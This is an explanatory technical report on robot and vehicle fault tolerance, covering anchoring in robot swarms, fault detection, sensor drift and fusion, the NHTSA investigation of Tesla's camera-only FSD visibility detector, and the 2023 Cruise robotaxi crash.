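An engineer might respond by adding robots, since a larger swarm has more to spare. An invented case shows the difficulty. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of a motor failure of this kind during a job, the failures are independent, and the swarm can tolerate one but not two. The chance of success is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

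0.99^*N* + *N* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*N*−1)

This gives 99.6% for 10 robots and 73.6% for 100. The larger swarm does worse because it has more robots that can become anchors. But the result holds only if 100 robots can tolerate no more anchors than 10 can. If the larger swarm could tolerate ten anchors, its chance of failure would be less than one in 100 million.

Bjerknes and Winfield's own model starts with the number of robots the task needs. A swarm of *N* robots works as long as at least *k* of them do. If *M* is the mean time between failures of one robot, each robot is still working at time *t* with probability *r* = e^(−*t*/*M*), and the swarm is still working with probability

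*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *r*^*i* × (1 − *r*)^(*N*−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. With *k* set at five and *M* at eight hours, the formula gives 99.5% for ten robots after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300. Carlson and Murphy obtained the eight-hour figure by tracking 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. In the first 100 minutes the swarm would travel about 12 metres.

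This version counts only the robots that are lost and ignores the time the others spend held back. To include anchoring, Bjerknes and Winfield made two changes. They assumed that the swarm can escape as long as no more than 10% of its robots have failed, because the ten e-pucks always got away from one anchor but often not from two. They also let the self-repair time grow with the size of the swarm. A swarm's width grows with √*N*, and Bjerknes had found that its speed falls in proportion to 1/√*N*. To leave a failed robot behind, the swarm has to move half its own width on average, so for constants *D* and *C* the time is

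(*D*√*N*/2) ÷ (*C*/√*N*) = (*D*/2*C*) × *N*

The 879 seconds measured with ten robots make this 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

Forty robots would therefore need 59 minutes to break free. In that time each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing, which is more than the 10% the swarm can tolerate, and the swarm's reliability is only about 50%. Twenty robots need 29 minutes and have a reliability of about 90%. A hundred need almost two and a half hours, during which about a quarter of them would fail, so the swarm would almost certainly stop for good. Tripling the mean time between failures to 24 hours, the figure Millard reports from a later study, raises the size at which a swarm is 90% reliable from 20 robots to 70.

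In the model, unlike the invented case, larger swarms can tolerate proportionally more anchors, but reliability still falls because each escape takes longer and more robots fail in the meantime. The exact figures are uncertain, however. The 10% tolerance comes from swarms of ten, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that it may not hold for larger ones. The eight-hour figure covers failures of every kind, yet the model treats them all as the worst kind, which leaves a robot immobile but still signalling. If only one failure in four were of that kind, the relevant mean time would be 32 hours, and much larger swarms would be workable.

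### How robust swarms are

Winfield and Nembrini, who found the anchoring problem, were at first fairly optimistic about swarms. In 2006 they complained that papers on swarms often claim robustness but seldom test it. They still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, and that they tolerate faults without special effort by the designer. Their failure mode and effects analysis supported this conclusion, since most of the faults they considered did the swarm no serious harm.

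One of their calculations pointed the other way. They assumed that a single robot with dead motors stops the whole swarm, while total failures matter only if every robot suffers one. If the two kinds of failure have probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₆ for each robot, the swarm's reliability is

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)^*N* − *p*₆^*N*

With *p*₁ at 0.1% and *p*₆ at 10%, the best size is between three and four robots, too few for most swarm tasks. Winfield and Nembrini warned about this result, and their assumption was too harsh. They report in a footnote to the same paper that simulated swarms could sometimes overcome the anchor.

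Real robots can also escape the pull of failed neighbours. Winfield (2008), in the blog post *Swarm Tolerance to Failure*, describes a filmed run in which eight working e-pucks eventually pulled away from two with dead motors. He called this evidence of very high fault tolerance, since a fifth of the swarm had failed in the worst possible way. But one run could not show how often to expect an escape. He and Bjerknes later reported ten runs with the same kind of failure, and four ended in breakdown.

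Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, repeated the task in simulation with some robots too low on power to move but still able to signal. A swarm of ten reached the beacon after about 600 seconds with no failures, 700 with one and 850 with two. With three failures, the swarm stopped around the failed robots and never reached the beacon. The simulated swarm coped better with two failures than the real one did, so the breaking point for ten robots is probably two or three failed robots and depends on details such as sensor noise.

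Timmis and colleagues also ran four real e-pucks until their batteries could no longer turn the wheels. The robots kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. This weakens the finding that a total loss of power is harmless, because a robot with a draining battery is first a potential anchor for nearly half an hour, about twice as long as one anchor held the real swarm on average.

How far the problem extends depends on the task. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, which needs several robots to interact, from parallel work, which any robot could finish alone. O'Keeffe's simulated robots do parallel work, fetching items from three sites in a ten-metre square arena. In one test he let the motors of six of the ten robots wear out. In the open arena, where every robot knew its own position, the healthy ones collected a median of 11 items each, against 10 with no faults. He then added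 corridors and made the robots rely on a chain of neighbours to locate themselves. There, the faults cut the healthy robots' median from four items to one, because broken robots blocked the corridors and left others without a position. So swarms can be robust without special measures when each robot can work alone and has room to drive around broken ones, but this evidence gives little reason to assume the same when robots depend on one another.

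### How robots can detect faults in one another

An obvious remedy is to switch the anchor off, which turns its partial failure into a total one. This would cut the delay from 879 seconds to about 387, by Bjerknes and Winfield's figures. But the faulty robot or one of its neighbours has to detect the fault first.

A robot can sometimes detect its own faults. Wheel encoders show whether each wheel turns when it should, and software can learn to recognise faults from the usual relation between commands and sensor readings. Christensen's thesis, *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, reports that a single trained detector could recognise several faults in both sensors and motors. But Millard points out that a robot with a dead battery or a frozen program cannot report anything. He also notes that a robot waiting its turn sends no commands to its motors, so a dead motor looks the same as a healthy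 one at rest.

Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo had robots watch each other, using an idea from fireflies that flash in unison. In the method described in IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to match its neighbours. Once the group flashes together, a robot that stays dark stands out. In tests on real and simulated robots, the method detected failed robots correctly and in good time. To simulate repair, working robots drove to the dark one and gripped it, and after 15 seconds it resumed work. Groups with this simulated repair survived fairly high failure rates.

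The flash is a form of heartbeat signal, and like other such signals it can continue after another part of the robot fails. Millard notes that a robot with dead motors would keep flashing in time with the rest, so the method would miss the fault that holds a swarm in place.

Millard's own method looks at movement. Each robot carries a copy of the program that its neighbours run and uses it to work out where a neighbour should have gone. It proceeds as follows:

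1. The observer records the positions and headings of the robots around it for five seconds, along with the internal state that each one broadcasts.
2. It then simulates those five seconds 30 times. The neighbour under test starts from its recorded position and runs its normal program, while the other robots repeat their recorded movements. Random noise makes each run slightly different.
3. The 30 end points mark out a region where a healthy robot would probably have finished. If the neighbour actually finished outside it, the observer classifies it as faulty.

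Millard tested this on simulated swarms of ten robots that followed Bjerknes's rules for staying together. For each fault he ran 100 simulations and counted how often observers classified the faulty robot correctly. The median was 99% both for dead motors and for a wheel turning at half speed. It was 95% for a power supply that cut out for two seconds at a time, and 80% for a robot that could not sense its neighbours at all. For a robot with a blind spot covering the front quarter of its view, it was 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

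A blind robot is hard to detect because observers normally use a neighbour's record of which robots it can see to fill gaps in their own. A blind robot sends an empty record, so the observer's simulation may leave out the same robots that the faulty one failed to see. The predicted path then matches the faulty path. Observers also flagged a robot that moved normally. When Millard corrupted only the internal state that the robot broadcast, they classified it as faulty 97% of the time. The fault was in the robot's messages, so inspecting its wheels would not have revealed it.

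The method copes well with several faults at once. The median stayed at 90% or more even with six of the ten robots faulty, because the observer replays whatever the others did, whether or not they behaved correctly. Methods that use neighbours as the standard of normal behaviour lack this advantage. In one that Millard reviews, each robot compares its foraging results with those of nearby robots, so a faulty robot will judge itself healthy if most of its neighbours have the same fault.

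False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. Each observer classified about three neighbours every five seconds, so ten robots would make about 360 classifications a minute. If only 1% of the classifications of healthy robots were wrong, the swarm would raise three or four false alarms a minute. It would have to combine many classifications before switching a robot off. The method also requires every robot to run its neighbours' program, which suits a swarm of identical machines better than a mixed one. Millard's tests ran in simulation, so the observer's model matched the world more closely than it would with physical robots.

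### Repair before the robot stops

A swarm that detects a faulty robot still has to deal with it. Timmis and colleagues tried having a healthy neighbour recharge each robot that had run out of power. This brought the whole swarm to the beacon after one or two failures. With three failures, the swarm still got stuck, and by 900 seconds half its robots had fallen to the minimum energy level. Sharing the recharging among three donors did not get the swarm to the beacon either.

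Switching off faulty robots can obstruct the rest of the swarm, as O'Keeffe's foraging simulation shows. His robots wore out gradually, each at its own rate. Under one policy, a worn robot was shut down on the spot and a replacement was sent. Under the other, predictive maintenance, the robot drove back to base for service while it still could. Robots abandoned under the first policy became obstacles. Others spent longer near them while finding a way past, so they were more likely to break down there too, and the obstacle grew. In the corridors, a few abandoned robots could stop the work completely.

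Timing matters for both policies. O'Keeffe first assumed a perfect detector that acted at a set level of wear. Predictive maintenance worked best when robots turned back at a condition of about 0.6 to 0.8. Robots that turned back earlier wasted time on needless trips, while those that turned back later worked badly for too long and struggled to get home. Shutdown worked best at lower values, from about 0.3 to 0.6, because an abandoned robot never returns to work.

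He then used a realistic detector, which records short patterns of each robot's speed, turning and power use and flags any pattern that keeps recurring in one robot but is rare in the rest. It caught motor faults at a median condition of 0.63, within the best range for a return to base, and sensor faults at 0.52, which is rather late. With this detector, predictive maintenance collected at least 64% more than shutdown in all but one of the combinations of task, arena and swarm size that allowed a comparison. Part of that advantage arose because the detector acts too early for shutdown to work well. Compared with shutdown at its ideal moment, predictive maintenance ranged from 16% worse to 50% better, and most results were close. The exception in both comparisons was a group of five robots that relied on each other for positioning in the open arena. Predictive maintenance did much worse there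 because five robots were too few to keep the chain together and each replacement sent out from base gave the group a fresh start.

O'Keeffe's results also come only from simulation. His robots wear out within minutes, and he assumes that each one that gets back to base receives whatever repair it needs. The detector needs at least five robots to work reliably. It looks for a robot that differs from the others, so it would probably miss wear that affects them all equally, as may well happen when robots enter service on the same day and work in the same dust.

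## Degraded sensors that still report valid data

A sensor that has begun to read wrongly is often hard to detect because its messages still arrive on time and every value lies within the normal range. The controller usually has no other measurement of the same quantity, so it acts on the wrong value as if it were correct. Motor wear is easier to catch early because a worn motor draws extra power, which a technician can detect by checking its current.

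### How sensors decline

| Decline | What it looks like in the data | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every reading is off by the same amount | A reference of known value, such as a mechanical stop |
| Drift | The offset grows over minutes or months | Repeated checks against the same reference |
| Scale error | The offset grows with the reading and vanishes at zero | Two references far apart |
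| Noise | Readings scatter more widely | The spread while the robot stands still |
| Frozen value | The reading never changes | A movement that should change it |
| Dropout | Messages are missing | Timestamps or message counters |
| Dead zone | The reading stays flat over part of the range | A slow sweep through the whole range |
| Dirt on a lens | A dark or blurred patch stays put while the scene moves | Comparison of many images |
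| Glare | Part of the image is uniformly white | A count of pixels at their maximum value |
| Fog or dust | Distant objects fade while near ones stay clear | Contrast that falls with distance |

A small offset in a sensor's readings can build up into a large error in calculations that use them. A gyroscope measures how fast a robot is turning, and software adds up its readings to get a heading. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second is too small to notice in any one reading, but it puts the calculated heading off by 36 degrees after an hour if nothing corrects it. A scale error can also arise outside the sensor. If a wheel has lost 2% of its radius to wear, a robot that counts the wheel's turns will calculate that it has travelled 100 metres when it has travelled only 98, even though its encoder is working perfectly.

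Noise is easier to spot, but software often filters it out before anyone looks at the data. Averaging 25 readings cuts random noise to a fifth, but at 100 readings a second it also makes the measurement lag by 0.12 seconds.

In Nguyen and colleagues' household robot simulator, noise, drift and scale errors develop gradually, while dropouts and dead zones start suddenly. Sudden faults are easier to trace because the log contains a clear change when the fault begins. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Yuliang and others, who added bias and noise to a robot's position signals and found that the outcome depended critically on whether the robot was planning a movement or carrying it out when the fault occurred.

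In fog, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of it remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car 25 metres ahead keeps about 47% of its contrast, and a car at 50 metres keeps 22%. The camera still delivers a complete image on time, and the detection software still returns a list of the objects it has found. If the fog hides a stopped lorry on an otherwise empty road, the list is empty, just as it would be if the lorry weren't there.

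### The biased encoder

If a technician sets the zero point of an elbow encoder carelessly, the encoder might read 2° too high. When the target is 30°, the controller moves the joint until the reading is 30°, which leaves the joint at 28°. The log shows no error, as with the loose shoulder encoder.

Feedback is what puts the joint in the wrong place. Let *r* be the target, *b* the bias and *d* the angle by which a load would push the joint away if the controller did nothing. The loop gain *L* is the number of degrees the controller would move the joint for each degree of measured error. The joint settles at

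*θ* = *L*/(1 + *L*) × (*r* − *b*) + *d*/(1 + *L*)

With a gain of 99, the controller removes 99% of the load's effect, so a weak motor can go unnoticed. It also passes 99% of the sensor's bias on to the joint's position. A higher gain makes the arm stiffer against loads but also makes it follow a bad sensor more closely. Controllers that add up the error over time behave at rest as if the gain were infinite, so the joint settles at exactly *r* − *b*, or 28°.

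The motor current is only weak evidence of the error. Holding the forearm at 28° above the horizontal instead of 30° takes about 2% more torque, but a slightly heavier cup would have the same effect. The two-degree error is still serious, because it is four times the largest offset that the controllers in the 2026 *Screw Attention* simulations tolerated with little loss.

An operator may work around the bias without knowing it. Operators teach many factory arms a position by guiding the arm there by hand and storing the encoder reading. If the joint is actually at 30°, the arm stores 32°. It later returns to a reading of 32°, and therefore to the right place. Only positions that software calculates, for example from a camera image, are wrong, so the camera seems to be at fault. If a technician then fits a correct encoder, every stored position will be off by two degrees, and the new encoder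 will seem to be faulty.

### Checking sensors against each other

A second sensor can expose a bias, provided the software compares the two before it combines them. Suppose a warehouse robot has two range sensors that measure the distance to a wall, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Sensor fusion merges such readings into one estimate. The usual formula weights each reading *z* by the inverse of its variance *σ*²:

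estimate = (*z*₁/*σ*₁² + *z*₂/*σ*₂²) ÷ (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

variance of the estimate = 1 ÷ (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

For two equally precise sensors, the estimate is the average of their readings, with a standard deviation of 0.07 metres. This standard deviation does not depend on the readings, so if the sensors report 4.0 and 4.5 metres, the software estimates 4.25 metres with the same uncertainty as if they had agreed. If 4.0 is correct, the estimate is off by more than three times its stated uncertainty.

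A consistency check starts with the difference between two sensors' readings. If the readings are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the standard deviation of their difference is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 metres. A gap of 0.5 metres is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations. Two healthy sensors with normally distributed errors would differ by at least that much about once in 2,500 comparisons.

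If sensor error alone produces a large gap in about one of every 2,400 comparisons, a robot that compares its sensors ten times a second would get a false alarm about every four minutes. Requiring two large gaps in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm a week, if successive errors are independent. Requiring more would reduce false alarms further, but the robot would use bad data for longer before detecting a real fault.

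The 0.5-metre gap between the two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault, because the first could be reading short or the second long. A third sensor allows a vote. If it reads 4.05 metres, it differs from the first by 0.05 metres and from the second by 0.45, so the second is the odd one out. The system can also take the middle value, as the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 did for most quantities. The result would still be 4.05 metres if the second sensor reported 50.

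Voting is based on the assumption that all the sensors should give the same reading. But a laser beam may pass through a glass door and measure the wall behind it, while an ultrasonic sensor measures the door, even though both are working correctly. With two lasers and one ultrasonic sensor, a robot that followed the majority would drive into the glass. Designers can have the robot use the nearest reading instead, but it will then also stop for obstacles that are not there.

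### Why slow drift and fog get through

Many robots have only one sensor for a quantity and compare each reading with a prediction. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for this, predicts the next value from the previous estimate and then adjusts the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. Engineers often add a rule that discards readings too far from the prediction.

Slow drift can pass this test indefinitely. Suppose a robot stands still while its position sensor drifts by 1 centimetre per reading, and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way from the prediction to each new reading. The gap between reading and prediction grows by 1 centimetre with each reading and shrinks by a fifth with each update, so it levels off at 5 centimetres. A rule that discards readings more than 30 centimetres from the prediction therefore never discards any. After 100 readings, the estimate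 is wrong by 96 centimetres. The prediction is not an independent check, because it is based on an estimate that the drifting sensor has already shifted.

Comparing two separate sensors detects drift better, since the gap between their readings keeps growing if only one drifts. If one range sensor drifted by a millimetre an hour, it would still take three weeks to differ from the other by 0.5 metres, and by then the fused distance would be 0.25 metres out. Averaging many comparisons would reveal the drift sooner. But some systems regularly recalibrate their sensors against each other, which would remove the gap and leave half the error in place.

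Shared causes are worse because they leave no gap at all. Suppose fog, heat or a bent mounting adds the same error *c* to two sensors that are measuring a true distance *x*. The difference between their readings is

(*x* + *c* + *n*₁) − (*x* + *c* + *n*₂) = *n*₁ − *n*₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their separate noise. The shared error cancels out, however large it is. As with the two laser scanners, the remedy for such a common-cause failure is a different kind of sensor. Fog droplets scatter visible light strongly but have little effect on a car radar's waves, which are about four millimetres long. Radar has weaknesses of its own, including a coarse picture that can make it hard to tell a stopped car from a sign above the road.

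A robot with only cameras has to look for signs of trouble in the images themselves, such as low contrast or saturated pixels. It is hard to do this without frequent false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one out of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector recognises 95% of the bad minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones. Over 1,000 minutes, it would give about ten false alarms and one correct one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more of the bad minutes.

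### Tesla's move to cameras alone

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating a detector of this kind in Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD can drive the car, but the person at the wheel has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone for FSD. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed a "degradation detection system" when it made this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

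Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the change. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), which is openly critical of Tesla, quotes private messages in which he wrote that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He accepted that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this and says Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk him out of the decision.

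Under the fusion formula, adding a second independent sensor always lowers the variance of the estimate, even if that sensor is poor, as long as the software knows how poor it is. Musk's claim can therefore hold only if the software misjudges the radar. That is quite possible, since a false echo from a bridge is not ordinary noise, and a car that treats it as a real obstacle may brake hard unnecessarily. But the argument is weakest in fog and glare. Suppose the camera's distance error is normally 1 metre and the radar's is 2 metres, so the camera gets 80% of the weight. If fog raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the radar should get 96%. The software would still have to detect that the camera had deteriorated, and a conflicting radar reading would be useful evidence of this.

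### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By the time the evaluation closed, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

NHTSA states that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

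A warning just before impact is of little use. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 139 metres to stop. If the alert comes one second before the car would hit a stationary car, the two are 30 metres apart and the driver will not have started braking by the time they collide. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, waiting until an obstacle appears would be too late at that speed, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

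The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report the following June and began developing an update to the detector the day after filing. Tesla found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is a weak result for the update, because an earlier alert might affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla did not report even a possible effect on the other six.

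Nine crashes cannot show how often the detector fails, because when it warns a driver in time there is usually no crash to report. A list of crashes therefore consists almost entirely of the detector's misses, and its diagnostic coverage could be high or low. The count of misses may also be incomplete. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

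Tesla's general safety figures do not settle the question either. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports the company's count of about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, against 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these numbers. They also average over all weather, so a system that did very well in sunshine and badly in fog could have the same averages.

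### The investigation since March 2026

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as the last step before the regulator either closes a case or presses for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This figure counts all cars equipped with FSD, including newer models than before, not just those known to have failed. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

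The regulator then sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the "alleged defect" as a failure of the detector to recognise a degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how much later the driver gets an alert, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. NHTSA also asks how often the detector was right and wrong in tests, and how many miles Teslas have covered with FSD each month. Tesla's answers could supply information missing from the list of crashes.

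One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA says appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the contents are not public.

NHTSA also asks for any studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. If most alerts were false, a quieter one might have helped keep drivers attentive, but it would also have made correct alerts easier to miss. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and needless braking, and how this affected the number of missed detections.

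On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from the camera chip's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum. It would also do little about thick fog or dust, which block most of the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and an assessment of whether the capability would have helped in each crash.

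The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including the photon-counting tests and the material on "Radar Saves Us". A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in October, still lists the case as an engineering analysis. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have announced neither a recall nor a finding that the alleged defect exists.

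Tesla has since changed the software under investigation again. It began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", but does not say how it defines such cases or what it compared. The new version also replaces the simple graphics on the car's screen with a realistic generated video of the surroundings. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, Tesla says that the same network that drives the car produces this video. If the network fails to detect a vehicle in fog, the vehicle may therefore be missing from the screen too, and a driver who checks the screen would see a clear road.

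## When the sensors work and recognition fails

Software can misinterpret good sensor data. A self-driving car's laser scanner may correctly measure the distance to a pedestrian while the software labels her as a vehicle or loses track of her from one moment to the next. The car then plans its movements using a false description and may drive smoothly towards her even though its sensors have detected her.

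### From sensor data to action

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how that car turned sensor data into movement. Most driverless cars have worked in roughly the same way, in five steps:

1. Detection finds laser points, radar echoes or pixels that seem to belong to one object, and gives the object a position.
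2. Classification assigns it a label from a fixed list. Uber's list was vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", for anything unknown.
3. Tracking matches the object to one detected a moment earlier, which gives its speed and direction.
4. Prediction extends its path into the future, using both its past movement and its label.
5. Planning chooses a manoeuvre that avoids all the predicted paths.

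Each step treats the results of earlier steps as correct. Suppose a woman is walking across a road towards the car's lane. She is 6 metres from the lane, and half a second later she is 5.3 metres from it, so she is moving at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in just under four more seconds. If the car will arrive at the same time, it has to slow down. But if the software has labelled her as a vehicle, it will probably predict that she will travel along the lane she is in, as vehicles usually do. The planner then won't slow the car for her, even though every measurement of her position is correct.

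When the software relabels an object, it can also lose track of the object's speed. It needs at least two positions of the same object to calculate a speed. If it treats the relabelled object as new, it keeps only the latest position and registers a walking person as stationary until the next measurement.

Even a good classifier would often make the software lose an object's history. Suppose it labels an object ten times a second and is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of ten correct labels in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the software would lose the object's history at least once in about 40% of one-second periods. Real errors cluster on unusual objects, such as a person pushing a bicycle, rather than occurring independently, so the software would track most pedestrians well and a few very badly.

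### Why a wrong label raises no alarm

The timing and range checks that produce most fault codes cannot detect a wrong label, because "vehicle" and "pedestrian" are both permitted values. To catch the error, the car would need independent information about what the object is, just as it would need independent information to catch a wrong sensor reading that arrives on time.

Classifiers usually give each label a score, and a low score can be a sign that the label is wrong. But a neural network may give a wrong label a high score, particularly for objects unlike those in its training data.

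Designers also have to decide what the car should do about an object it cannot identify. Uber's software assumed that such an object was stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Driverless taxis from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, made an emergency stop for an unidentified obstacle ahead because it might be a person. In the crash that ended Cruise's taxi service in San Francisco, this rule helped only until the taxi had stopped.

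### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody on board. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) along the road. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two firms' reports. The table gives times relative to when the taxi hit the woman.

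| Time | Taxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The woman steps into a crosswalk ahead, against the signal |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 s | none given | Oncoming traffic stops her in the next lane |
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 s | none given | The taxi's software drops its track of her |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
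| −0.3 s | none given | The software labels her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 s | none given | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | starts to rise | The taxi moves off again |
| 5.8 s | none given | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
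| 8.8 s | 0 mph | The taxi comes to rest |

Recognition worked well at first. The software had tracked the woman for half a minute before she stepped into the crosswalk, and it correctly predicted that she would clear the taxi's lane in time. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

After a car threw the pedestrian, she no longer had a walker's posture or speed, which probably made it harder for the taxi's software to match her to its earlier track. Between 2 seconds and 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her, the software labelled and tracked her only intermittently, and for part of that time the taxi gently accelerated. When it braked, it was responding to occupied space on the road, not to the pedestrian it had been tracking.

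Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had begun to brake when she entered its lane. She was then about 6.6 metres away, and a car travelling at 18.4 mph needs about 4.2 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. That leaves just over a quarter of a second for the software and brakes to respond, which is too short for a human driver but possible for a computer.

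After the impact, the taxi's software had to either keep the car where it was or pull it over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the decision depended on the kind of collision, including who was involved, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software relied on its tracks from just before the impact, when the car's own body hid much of the woman from its laser scanners. It classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over.

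Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent blamed for this decision. The taxi's software did not locate the woman, it mislabeled the collision as a side impact, and it misjudged the taxi's position because of a mapping error. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to pull over. Cruise describes the mapping error as a contributing factor and the side-impact label as the main cause.

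The taxi could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because the woman's body resisted its movement and the left front wheel began to spin. According to notes by Luu on Quinn Emanuel's report, the software detected that the wheels were turning at different speeds and wrongly diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor, which made the taxi stop. The taxi never recognised the person underneath it, although a camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither labelled nor tracked them.

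### What the investigators found and what Koopman argues

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that designers also have to account for functional insufficiencies, the shortfalls that remain when nothing is broken. Using another taxi from the fleet would have made no difference, because they all ran the same collision software. Cruise nevertheless recalled the software on 950 systems as defective. Exponent's finding and the recall are compatible if "failure" means a departure from the specification and "defect" includes an unsafe specification.

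Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Koopman calls this narrowly true, but argues that a driverless car must respond reasonably to other people's mistakes. He makes three main criticisms of the taxi's behaviour:

- It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, which he thinks may have broken a Californian rule that drivers must slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.
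- It did not treat a pedestrian stranded in the next lane, or even the collision that followed, as a sign of danger.
- It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for Cruise's remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

The last criticism is the hardest to answer because it does not depend on better recognition. The taxi had just hit something that might have been a person, and waiting would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong label. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The first criticism explains the injuries less well, since the woman had safely left the taxi's lane before the Nissan hit her. But a lower speed would have given the taxi more time to respond when she came back into its lane.

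Koopman also objects that Exponent changed its standard of comparison. Exponent accepted the taxi's acceleration towards a pedestrian because the software could predict that she would be out of the way, but it excused the late braking because a human driver could not have reacted in time.

Koopman had no crash data and relied on reports that Cruise had commissioned. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel, which wrote one of them, had both Cruise and GM as clients. He adds that Exponent's analysis is so heavily redacted that even the number of cameras on the car is missing. The reports' admissions are therefore more convincing than their excuses. Smith also warns that blaming only the driverless car ignores the human driver, who hit the woman and fled.

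The woman's position is still in dispute. Cruise told regulators that the Nissan had thrown her onto the ground in front of the taxi, and said the defect could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground. Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the taxi's bonnet, because remote staff saw her there on video. If he is right, the defect may have affected more kinds of collision than Cruise described.

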